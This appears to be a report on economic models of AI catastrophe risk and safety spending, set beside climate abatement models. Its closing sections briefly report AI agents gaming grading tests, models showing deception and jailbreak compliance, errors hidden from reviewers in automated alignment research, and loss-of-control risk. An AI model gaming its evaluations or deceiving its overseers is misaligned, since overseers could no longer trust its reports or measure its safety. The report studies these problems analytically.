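In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts his main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but questions the value of life he uses. She points out that people normally pay for safety that protects themselves, such as safer cars or their own vaccines. They may not pay as much per life to prevent extinction, since doing so also protects everyone who didn't contribute.

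She tests this with US spending on asteroid deflection, which she estimates at $3 billion, generously counted. She estimates that it cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, the spending saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million. If his value of life were a tenth as large, the optimal spending would be zero even in his published calculation, where the test value would fall from 4.2 to 0.42.

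Governments may have spent more or less on asteroid defence than they should. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. She also notes that the figure would be higher if the first dollars spent on asteroid defence did more than later ones, or if it included the ongoing cost of monitoring. Her comparison is better evidence of what governments are likely to pay than of what extinction would cost.

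Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending, and Chevalier takes him to mean that each national government pays on behalf of its own citizens. That reading makes the case for spending look weaker than it would for a group of countries acting together. If spending one year of American GDP removes half of the mitigable risk, whoever supplies the money, then the same share of income from every country would fund nearly four times as much safety work, because world output is nearly four times as large. If the value of a life is also proportional to income in each country, the single-unit test value rises from 0.42 to about 1.6, and the best spending is roughly 1.7% of world GDP a year. Chevalier expects countries not to cooperate like this in practice. Poorer countries have more to gain from AI in the short run, and they could rely on richer countries' safety research or even take more risks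 themselves.

Lashkari doubts that safety spending is separate from decisions about AI itself. Most of the proposals he reviews would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so their cost would include delayed benefits as well as research budgets. In Jones's model, income grows at the same rate whatever people spend on safety. Spending on alignment research fits that assumption reasonably well, but a rule that postpones the release of a powerful system does not, because its cost depends on what the system would have been worth.

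## Models in which safety knowledge accumulates

Jones's model has one moment of danger, at the end of a decade, after which safety spending stops. In other economists' models, people face some hazard every month or year. They can lower it by giving up consumption in each period or by doing research whose results keep protecting them later.

### Hazards that depend on a stock

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, borrows the idea of a stock-dependent hazard from environmental economics, citing Maureen Cropper (1976), Harry Clarke and William Reed (1994), Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel (1996), and Stephen Polasky and colleagues (2011).

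In a made-up example, a factory adds 10 tons of phosphorus a year to a lake that never clears it, and every 10 tons raise the yearly chance of the fish dying out by 0.1 percentage points. After ten years, that chance is 1% a year. If the factory then closes, the chance stays at 1% because the phosphorus is still there. Skipping one year's discharge lowers the chance in every later year.

In the AI models, the stock that raises the hazard is technology, which also produces the benefits. A planner who stops adding to it gives up further benefits, so the models need some way for people to lower the hazard at a given level of technology.

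### Risk that rises and then falls

One way is to give up consumption. Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of pollution lets a growing economy choose cleaner but less productive methods, and in it environmental damage first rises and then falls as the economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a formula that they call closely analogous to Stokey's:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

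Here δ is the yearly hazard of an existential catastrophe, and δ̄, α and β are constants. A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume. They consume a fraction x of that maximum, and the rest, 1 − x, goes to safety, for example to detecting pandemics or to the output lost when a government bans a risky process.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. With their illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything. If people instead hold consumption constant and put the whole gain into safety, x falls to a half and the hazard is 2 × ¼, or half its old level. If β were below α, holding consumption constant would raise the hazard. Only ever-falling consumption could then prevent a catastrophe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that decline as another way of destroying civilisation.

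The formula also gives a cost curve, as Jones's does. At β = 2, removing half of the hazard costs 29% of output, removing 90% costs 68%, and removing 99% costs 90%. The cost is convex and no backstop limits it, so the hazard reaches zero only when people consume nothing. Each year's spending reduces the hazard only in that year.

Growiec and Prettner doubt that hazard rises as steeply with wealth as this formula implies. In *The Economics of p(doom)* they use what they call more conservative forms, including one in which the hazard rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption. Ten doublings of consumption then add ten equal amounts to the hazard, whereas in the power formula with α = 1 and no safety spending they multiply it by 1,024. Growiec and Prettner still describe the warnings from these milder forms as sharp.

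### Why richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner starts out spending nothing on safety. The reason is a comparison between what the first 1% of consumption is worth to people and what it buys. Giving it up lowers the hazard by β percent, so the planner begins when

β × δ × v = A^(1−γ)

The left side is the gain, where v is the value of civilisation's expected future. The right side is the loss, which depends on γ, a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, a 1% cut in consumption hurts a rich person and a poor person equally. Above 1, it hurts the rich person less.

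They simulate the model with γ = 1.5 and technology that grows 2% a year, and suggest treating the first year as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The table gives values calculated from their formulas.

| Year of the simulation | Yearly hazard with no safety spending | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Pain of a 1% cut in consumption, relative to year 0 |
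|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.8 | 100% |
| 75 (about today) | 0.11% | 4.0 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 5.7 | 37% |

Around year 100, the benefit of safety spending catches up with its cost. By then the hazard has grown more than sevenfold, the future is worth more because people in it will be richer, and giving up consumption hurts about a third as much as it once did. After that, the planner spends more on safety every year. In the long run, the share of output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year, though consumption itself still grows by 0.8% a year, and the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. The planner ends up devoting nearly all output to safety, far more than the 1% of GDP in Jones's paper.

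Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar hump for inequality. Even with a falling hazard, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. In this model that happens when γ is above 1. The value of the future then levels off, so the hazard has to shrink exponentially to keep the two sides of the planner's condition equal. At γ = 1 the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Below 1 the hazard settles at a constant level. With γ at 1.5, the chance of surviving indefinitely from year 75 is about 65%.

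The 65% figure is illustrative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took γ, the discount rate and the growth rate from other economic research. They chose the hazard's constants to give a hazard of about 0.1% today and a peak near year 100 that is easy to see on a graph. They have some evidence from Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's work on cost-effectiveness that the returns to safety effort diminish, but no evidence that establishes a β of 2.

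Trammell and Aschenbrenner also concede that their model has an unappealing feature, shared by Stokey's, in which the planner spends nothing on safety for a century and then rather a lot. People already spend something. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, put spending specifically on reducing it at roughly $100 million a year in 2020, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much larger. Their model has zero early spending because it assumes that the first dollar has only a modest effect, and the same assumption produces zero spending in Jones's model. If the first dollars were extremely productive, safety spending would start at once, but the long-run path wouldn't change because it depends on what the formula implies when x is close to zero.

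### Whether faster growth is safer

In the model, faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk. If each technology level has its own yearly hazard and the world has to pass through each one in turn to reach the safe ones, moving twice as fast halves the time at each level and so halves the risk there. Stopping is the worst choice, because a constant hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years and eventually to certainty.

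In the simulation, jumping today to the technology of ten years from now raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Under the planner's policy, the prospect of faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which can justify extra safety spending before the growth arrives.

All of this concerns state risk, the danger of having a technology in the world. Developing a new technology may also be dangerous, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If each experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk. If running several at once is more dangerous than running the same number in sequence, speed adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* examines which growth rate minimises risk, and its abstract concludes that this rate "is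 typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from that version reprinted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, the two risks together can make the best rate finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

In the 2024 model, safety knowledge does not accumulate. The planner's choice depends only on the current technology level and the value of the future, not on what earlier decades spent on safety. Grubb and colleagues objected to the same feature in DICE's abatement cost function. The first draft, Aschenbrenner (2019), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead let safety knowledge build up through directed technical change, the approach that Acemoglu and his co-authors applied to clean energy. Scientists in that model divide their effort between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that make people safer, as they do in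 Jones's 2016 model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that a larger economy faces a larger yearly risk in Aschenbrenner's model, all else equal, whereas in Jones's model growth is merely less valuable than safety and competes with it for researchers.

### Gan's equation for safety knowledge

Gan reintroduces a stock of safety knowledge, but models it over months instead of centuries. He has written four related working papers alone, all dated 2026. He discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and says he checked all of its output.

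He models an AI company, or "lab", that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research to build stronger models, and safety research. At "full speed" these get 45%, 50% and 5%. The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months.

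The hazard per month is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k × speed is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. These are the state risk and transition risk of the growth models, though Gan calls the second step hazard. Both rise steeply with capability. The stock of safety knowledge, S, scales down the whole hazard. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. Unlike Jones's formula, this one has no floor, so enough knowledge can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero.

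Knowledge grows each month by σ × y(s), where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and

y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At the usual 5% share, y is 1 and knowledge grows by σ, which Gan sets at 0.086. The next table shows the results for other shares.

| Share of computing power for safety | Learning speed, y | Later hazard removed per month | Hazard remaining after a year | Months needed to halve the hazard |
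|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4.2% | 0.60 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.3% | 0.36 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 12.1% | 0.21 | 5.4 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17.0% | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% | 0.06 | 2.9 |

In the top row, a lab that does no safety research still removes 40% of the later hazard in a year. Gan justifies this by arguing that a lab learns from studying the models it has already released. In effect, half of the usual progress comes with time alone, much as DICE's backstop price falls over time, though far faster than 1% a year. The climate models with a stock of research knowledge have a similar structure, with one part that grows by itself and another that grows with the square root of research effort. Gan doesn't make either comparison.

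The model also assumes, less obviously, that learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety research and not on the amount. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a constant 5% share uses four times as much after a year but produces knowledge no faster. This amounts to assuming that safety research gets harder at the same rate as computing power grows.

### Where the 8.3% comes from

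Since nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, Gan fits this effect in four steps to two judgments by the AI Futures Project. The project puts the chance of losing control of AI in a full-speed takeoff at 75%. It judges that a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps that risk, would cut the chance to about 40%.

1. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% probability to 0.511.
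2. Gan assumes that the regime amounts to a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and computing power held constant.
3. The pause itself adds about 0.018, because the existing model stays slightly dangerous while the lab waits.
4. The knowledge from the pause therefore has to shrink the rest from 1.386 to 0.493, or to 0.356 of its former size. Spread over 12 months, that is 8.3% a month.

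The result is sensitive to the second judgment. If the project had estimated a 60% chance of catastrophe under the regime, the same steps would give 3.6% a month, and an estimate of 20% would give 14.5%. The mapping in step 2 is also an assumption, because the project's regime is a set of rules about risk assessment, not a pause.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) says which of the model's inputs he fitted, which he assumed and which he took from the AI Futures Project, and he cautions that the numbers are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk. Others put the starting risk much lower, including the AI researchers whose survey answers Jones cites and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

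### Whether a lab can keep both promises

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline. The ceiling in his scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no advance may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because by then a foreign rival could have caught up. The equations above give a minimum length for any takeoff that respects the ceiling.

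1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.
2. This is about 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge has to halve the hazard 5.8 times, so S must reach 4.05.
3. With all computing power in safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month.
4. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 of delay, so the two promises are compatible if safety research is as productive as Gan's fit implies. If it is less than 57% as productive, 30 months isn't enough, and no rule can keep both promises. The fit matters most here. Refitting the model to a 60% outcome for the regulated case, with the same ceiling, raises the minimum time needed to about 31.5 months, which makes the promises incompatible.

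The 17.2 months are only a lower limit, because they leave no computing power for development. Gan constructs a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first year the lab stops advancing and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, following that path takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety research. The lab therefore keeps learning at nearly the maximum rate while it catches up, but customers get nothing for 30 months.

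The next table gives three forms of the policy. A productivity of 1 means that safety research works as well as the fit implies.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 1 | Value of customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
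| Learn for 12 months, then return to a 5% safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The headline result in Gan's paper is an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% is for the first policy at a productivity of 0.69, the lowest at which it still works, while the 75% assumes a productivity of 1. By the same equations, full speed at a productivity of 0.69 would carry a risk of about 88%, so the gap is wider when productivity is equal. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither supply a workable policy nor rule one out.

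Most of the fall in risk comes from the learning policy, and little comes from the ceiling itself. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. The actual risk is far lower because the hazard is close to the ceiling only at the end. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability of catastrophe directly.

Competition between countries can undo the benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country that is six months behind and keeps racing while the leader obeys the ceiling. The leader's risk falls but the world's risk rises, because the slowdown comes late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. If both countries pause and do matched safety research that each can verify, an agreement stays worth keeping for 25.5 months in the paper's example, compared with 18.9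 months without the research.

### When early knowledge goes out of date

Learning first works because methods developed on today's models still protect much stronger ones. Gan tests what happens if they don't, using a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research into safety. When all knowledge carries over, the best time for the pause is the very beginning, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. When half of the knowledge fades over the takeoff and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best start is month 9.2, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The fading roughly doubles the remaining risk, while the timing hardly changes it. With fading, learn-then-replay also needs a productivity higher than the fitted value.

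A one-month pause is worthwhile if the knowledge it adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of using the current model for another month. On the full-speed path, with safety research at its usual share, a one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. From month 15.9 onward, a pause increases cumulative hazard, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for the added knowledge to make safer.

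Slowing down is also harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends longer at every dangerous level without learning anything, as in the growth model. Gan considers a rule that reserves about 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety, which slows capability research enough to use the full year of delay. If safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making labs do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points.

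### Spending early or spending later

Gan's results favour spending on safety early, while the growth models favour spending later. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society spends nothing at first and more as it gets richer. In Gan's companion paper on who should pay for safety computing power, a regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Under that limit, the lab should use most of its safety computing power early. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%. If it is 25%, the chance falls to 14%.

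He gives three reasons for the difference. His regulator values lost services the same at every date, so there is no growing wealth to make later sacrifices easier. The danger ends when the takeoff ends, so knowledge gained late protects less. And learning depends on the share of computing power, so waiting until the lab has more computing power doesn't help.

Gan's assumption that some safety learning needs no dedicated work also makes delay a powerful way to reduce risk. In his model of competing labs, forcing each lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Coordinating on a slower pace, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69, lowers it to 4.1%. The 25% share is five times the usual one, but it speeds up learning by only 62% because half of the learning doesn't depend on it. Nearly four times as many months bring nearly four times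 as much knowledge. If all learning required dedicated work, the larger share would speed it up by 124%, and a pause without safety research would add no knowledge.

The same assumption also determines whether each kind of model favours speeding up or slowing down. For Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety comes from wealth, so faster growth brings it sooner. For Gan, safety knowledge accumulates largely with the passage of time, so a slower lab has more of it at each stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which the hazard from a given level of technology A falls over time, however fast A grows. The hazard is A / (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If A grows like the square root of t, the total hazard is finite and people may survive indefinitely. If A grows faster than t, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Acceleration can therefore be fatal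 in this example because safety depends on time, which the rest of their model leaves out.

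## Whether the curves can be fitted to data

Jones assumed how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and Gan estimated the productivity of safety research from forecasters' opinions. Climate economists have long argued over whether governments should rely on models with so little evidence, mostly models of the harm from warming. Economists can check the cost of cutting emissions much more directly, but nobody has comparable measurements for AI safety.

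### Pindyck's objection

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called integrated assessment models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argued that modellers are so free to choose equations and parameters that they can get almost any answer, and that using a computer makes the answer look scientific. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015, journal version 2017), he compared two estimates of the social cost of carbon, Nordhaus's of $11 a ton and Nicholas Stern's of more than $200. He attributed most of the gap to the discount rate and said that the choice of model hardly mattered.

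He also objects to two of the equations inside the models. One gives the climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide:

sensitivity = λ0 / (1 − f)

Here λ0 is the warming without feedbacks, and f is the strength of feedbacks such as changes in clouds. If λ0 is 1.2 °C, f values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give warming of 3, 4 and 6 °C, so a small error in f causes a large error in the estimated warming. Pindyck thinks scientists may never determine f precisely.

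Pindyck calls the damage function "completely made up". Modellers choose its parameters to give small losses at 2 to 4 °C of warming, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his 2008 figures by citing a UN climate report that had taken them from a survey of integrated assessment models. Pindyck calls this "a bit circular".

Pindyck compares a damage function that depends on the square of warming, as in DICE, with one that depends on the cube. If both give a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C, they give losses of 1.4% and 0.9% at 2 °C, a difference that economists would struggle to detect. At 6 °C they give 11% and 20%. He considers such figures meaningless above about 5 °C, yet he thinks the chance of a catastrophe matters most for the social cost of carbon.

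Modellers often respond to uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer solves the model thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters. Pindyck argues that this doesn't help if nobody knows the right distributions to draw from, or even the right equation. He tried three plausible distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid the warming.

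### Asking experts instead

Pindyck would replace the models with a short calculation that uses experts' estimates. In his example, the experts estimate that without climate policy there is a 20% chance of a 10% fall in output in 50 years, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall, for an expected loss of 7.5%. They then estimate how many tons of emissions the world would have to cut to rule out these outcomes. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the avoided losses divided by the number of tons.

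To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose that world output would be $100 trillion a year, that the loss would be permanent once it began, and that avoiding it would require cutting emissions by 1,000 billion tons. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of the loss is $57 trillion, so the social cost of carbon is $57 a ton. At 5% it is $13, and at 1% it is $456.

Pindyck acknowledges that the answer still depends heavily on the discount rate. His method has the advantage that anyone can see where the numbers come from. He also argues that a model's equations already express the modeller's expert opinion. He compares climate policy to insurance and, rather than recommending waiting, suggests that a carbon tax at the US government's estimate of the social cost of carbon at the time, $21 or $33 a ton, could be a reasonable start.

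### Whether the objection applies to cost curves

Pindyck mentions abatement costs as one of the six parts of a climate policy analysis and notes that estimating them requires projections of technical change. His complaints concern the value of future consumption, the climate sensitivity and the damages, and he doesn't call abatement costs arbitrary.

Part of his argument applies to cost curves anyway. Two of the modified DICE curves considered earlier match the IPCC's estimate of a 43% cut at $50 a ton, but the last ton costs $193 on one and $629 on the other. Data on cheap emissions cuts can't show which curve is right, just as small losses at 2 °C can't show whether damage grows with the square or the cube of warming.

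The objection to Monte Carlo simulation applies more strongly to Jones's model. His 10 million runs varied the risk and the effectiveness of spending but always used the same exponential formula. A curve with a steeper start can justify some spending where his formula gives zero, and drawing more values from his ranges would not reveal this.

### Replies from modellers

Pindyck expected economists such as John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock to find his verdict too harsh. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, separates two kinds of model. Detailed process models study ways of cutting emissions and the effects of warming, and don't necessarily combine all the damage into a single figure. More aggregated models, such as DICE, calculate emissions paths and carbon prices. Pindyck's objection is weaker for costs, because a process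 model can estimate the cost of an emissions cut without a damage function. DICE takes its backstop price from process models.

*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, by Metcalf and Stock, suggests treating the US government's social cost of carbon as a process that produces updated estimates rather than as a single number. This is a good answer if better evidence keeps arriving, but it is less convincing for damages at 6 °C, where there is little evidence to update from.

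In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (2017), Nordhaus defends calibration, which means setting a model's parameters from outside evidence instead of estimating them statistically from data. He considers it necessary when a model is very complex or the relevant data don't exist, and points out that climate scientists and engineers do the same. He agrees that damages have been the most difficult part. He doesn't name Pindyck in this paper or in the other one most relevant to the dispute.

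Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, looks for a substitute for statistical tests, which he says have not proven useful for these models. He changes the 1992 version of DICE one part at a time until it matches the 2016 version. Over these steps, the estimated social cost of carbon for 2015 rises from about $5 to $31 a ton, adjusted for inflation.

| Part of DICE that Nordhaus revised | Change in the social cost of carbon for 2015 |
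|---|---|
| Carbon cycle | +66% |
| Damage function | +59% |
| Value of future consumption | +47% |
| Level of world output | +36% |
| Productivity growth | +15% |
| Abatement cost function | 0% |
| Emissions per dollar of output | −9% |
| Everything else | About +23% |

The zero for abatement costs doesn't show that Nordhaus estimated them correctly in 1992. He calculates these figures for a world without new climate policy, where people abate almost nothing, so abatement costs can hardly affect the results. As the earlier sections showed, the cost curve mainly determines how far to cut emissions, which this exercise doesn't examine.

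Nordhaus also reports that the 1992 version projected 0.607 tons of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output for 2015, but the actual figure was 0.350. In the 2023 cost function, the cost of zero emissions is proportional to this ratio, so an error of the same size would overstate that cost by 73%. He attributes much of the error to his measurement of output, which was too low.

### Testing a model against history

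Climate scientists test their models by running them over past decades and comparing the results with weather records. Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, did the same with the part of DICE that predicts economic growth. In DICE, growth comes largely from rising productivity, which grows at a gradually declining rate. The growth forecast matters for climate policy because the richer people are in the future, the less they will value an extra dollar. At common settings, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today if consumption grows by 1% a year, and $0.70 if it grows by 2%.

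Millner and McDermott used American data from 1870 to 2010 and followed three steps:

1. They fitted the productivity equation to a stretch of history, such as 1870 to 1920.
2. They used it to forecast output over the following decades, and made the task easier by giving the model the actual future size of the workforce.
3. They checked whether actual growth fell within the forecast's 95% range.

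The equation fitted the years up to 1920 well, but the forecast from that date greatly underestimated productivity after the Second World War. Millner and McDermott repeated the exercise from every possible starting year. When they used 30 years of data to forecast the next 30, actual growth fell outside the forecast range in most years. The 50-year forecasts did well after the war but poorly before it.

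The test covers one country and only the growth part of DICE. Millner and McDermott didn't test the damage function, because the world has not warmed enough to test it, and they didn't test abatement costs. They argue that expert opinion can't replace such tests, because asking experts for a model's parameters explores the range of results but takes the model's equations as given.

They recommend using several models with different structures when historical data can't show which is right, and using decision rules that don't assume the probabilities are known.

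### Why abatement costs have better evidence

Much of the cost side of DICE would meet Millner and McDermott's requirement that economists be able to test it, even where the existing estimates are wrong. Economists can record what companies paid to build solar farms in 2020, for example, and compare those prices with earlier forecasts. Way and colleagues checked the solar projections this way, and economists have made similar comparisons for efficiency programmes and environmental regulations.

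Engineers can estimate abatement costs before anyone builds a plant. They know roughly how much energy it takes to capture a ton of carbon dioxide at a cement works, and can price that energy. The simple climate equations in models such as DICE have a similar advantage, because they can be calibrated to large global climate models. *The Climate in Climate Economics* proposes doing this with four standard test cases.

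Evidence is scarcest for the last tons of emissions, since no country has yet paid to remove them. Barrage and Nordhaus took the median of a group of process models, but models can agree and still be wrong, as the solar projections were when they all predicted that costs would fall slowly. Nordhaus warns that the spread between models may greatly understate the real uncertainty.

### What researchers have measured about AI safety

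To fit a safety production function in the same way, an economist would need to know how much each amount of safety work reduced the probability of catastrophe. The available data on the amount of work are patchy, and they include only proxies for the reduction in probability.

The most direct recent measurement of safety research comes from a study in Anthropic's programme for research fellows. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a target model, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

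The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' methods and 68 with the human researchers' methods.

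Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. This somewhat supports Gan's choice to measure safety research in computing power rather than researchers, at least for problems with a clear score.

The 85% would be the share of mitigable risk removed, the quantity on Jones's curve, only if the benchmarks covered every route to catastrophe. If the behaviour they measure accounts for a fifth of the cumulative hazard (an invented figure) and the improvement carries over perfectly to real use, cutting that fifth by 85% lowers the whole hazard by 17%. Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe would then fall to about 68%, and Jones's 1% to about 0.83%.

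The improvement may not carry over perfectly, because a model could learn to behave well in situations that resemble a test and still misbehave elsewhere. The score would then rise while the hazard stayed the same. The study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, although a version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title describes the evidence better, since the agents need a benchmark and someone must understand a failure before writing a benchmark for it.

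In another study, Anthropic had AI agents work on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents made progress on problems whose results could be graded, but also found unexpected ways to raise their scores without solving them. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is now designing good tests. The lack of good tests also limits economists who want to measure the output of safety research.

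*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect unnoticed errors in automated alignment research. Training pushes AI agents towards the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and the agents may produce arguments that people cannot evaluate. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Even correct results could be combined into an overconfident safety assessment. If a company released a dangerous model because of such an assessment, its safety research would have increased the hazard.

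### Safeguards that block harmful requests

Safeguard classifiers are separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. They look more like the abatement measures on the invented island, because a company can measure the computing power they use and count the attacks they stop. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 test attacks succeed without a classifier and 40 succeed with one, which uses 20% more computing power. A later version works equally well with only 2% more. The cost of blocking an attack has then fallen by 90%, and the company could plot the decline on a curve much like those for solar panels.

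But the company has measured the success of single attempts, and attackers can try again. If each independent attempt has a 4% chance of success, someone who makes 50 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Risk then falls much less than the drop from 800 to 40 suggests. Blocking accounts that make repeated attempts would help, so a classifier's benefit also depends on the company's other safeguards.

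A successful attack leads to catastrophe only if the attacker wants to cause mass harm, the model's answer helps them, and the rest of their plan works. This kind of classifier also mainly guards against human misuse, while the catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of control over AI. A company could therefore measure its classifier's performance perfectly and still learn little about the hazard in Gan's equation.

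### Spending and computing power

The spending estimates above are too rough to fit a curve to. Growiec and Prettner say only that spending is close to zero, and Ord's figure covers all existential risks. The shares of computing power in Gan's model aren't measurements either. The usual 5% for safety research is his assumption, and the 25% minimum comes from an example in an AI Futures Project proposal.

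Better accounting could improve these numbers, but someone would have to decide what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Gan notes that a regulator enforcing a minimum safety share would need to see how a company classifies its computing power and what safety research it publishes.

Even a perfect figure for AI safety spending would measure only effort. Economists knew what governments spent on early solar subsidies and could observe solar prices throughout, but they still disagree about how much of the fall in prices the subsidies caused. For AI safety, they can't even observe the result. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research. Gan finds this encouraging but points out that it doesn't give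 regulators a figure to work with.

### Expert judgments about catastrophe

Economists who model AI risk already work much as Pindyck recommends. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of losing control of AI in a full-speed takeoff is an expert judgment. So is the 40% chance under regulation that Gan uses to calibrate the effect of safety research. Gan's equations are simple enough for readers to trace the effect of each number, which was Pindyck's main demand.

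The 75% judgment describes the danger if nothing changes, like the probabilities climate experts gave for a fall in output, while the 40% judgment also includes an opinion about how well a set of rules would work. In Pindyck's climate example, the experts only have to say how many tons of emissions the world must avoid, and engineers can then price the tons. Safety research has no unit like the ton that connects the cost of the work to the size of the danger, so forecasters have to judge the whole effect at once.

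Pindyck expected climate scientists and economists to agree fairly easily on a range of answers. Agreement looks harder for AI, where the estimates mentioned earlier run from 5% to 75%. Some of the gap exists because the estimates answer different questions, since the 75% assumes a full-speed takeoff and the surveys of AI researchers don't.

Experience will correct these judgments slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the hazard at 1% a month, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer initially finds them equally credible. After five years without a catastrophe, the observer should still give the first forecaster about a 37% chance of being right, because even at 1% a month there is a 55% chance of getting through five years. By contrast, ten years of solar prices were enough to show that the modellers' projections were wrong.

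## What carries over from climate models to AI safety

There is so little data on the returns to AI safety spending that the recommended amount of spending depends heavily on which equation an economist picks. Climate economists have tried many such equations and learned what goes wrong with some of them. That experience is useful for AI to the extent that the two problems are similar.

Few published papers compare climate abatement models with models of AI safety spending, so most of the parallels below, including all the calculations that combine two models, are this report's inferences from the published formulas.

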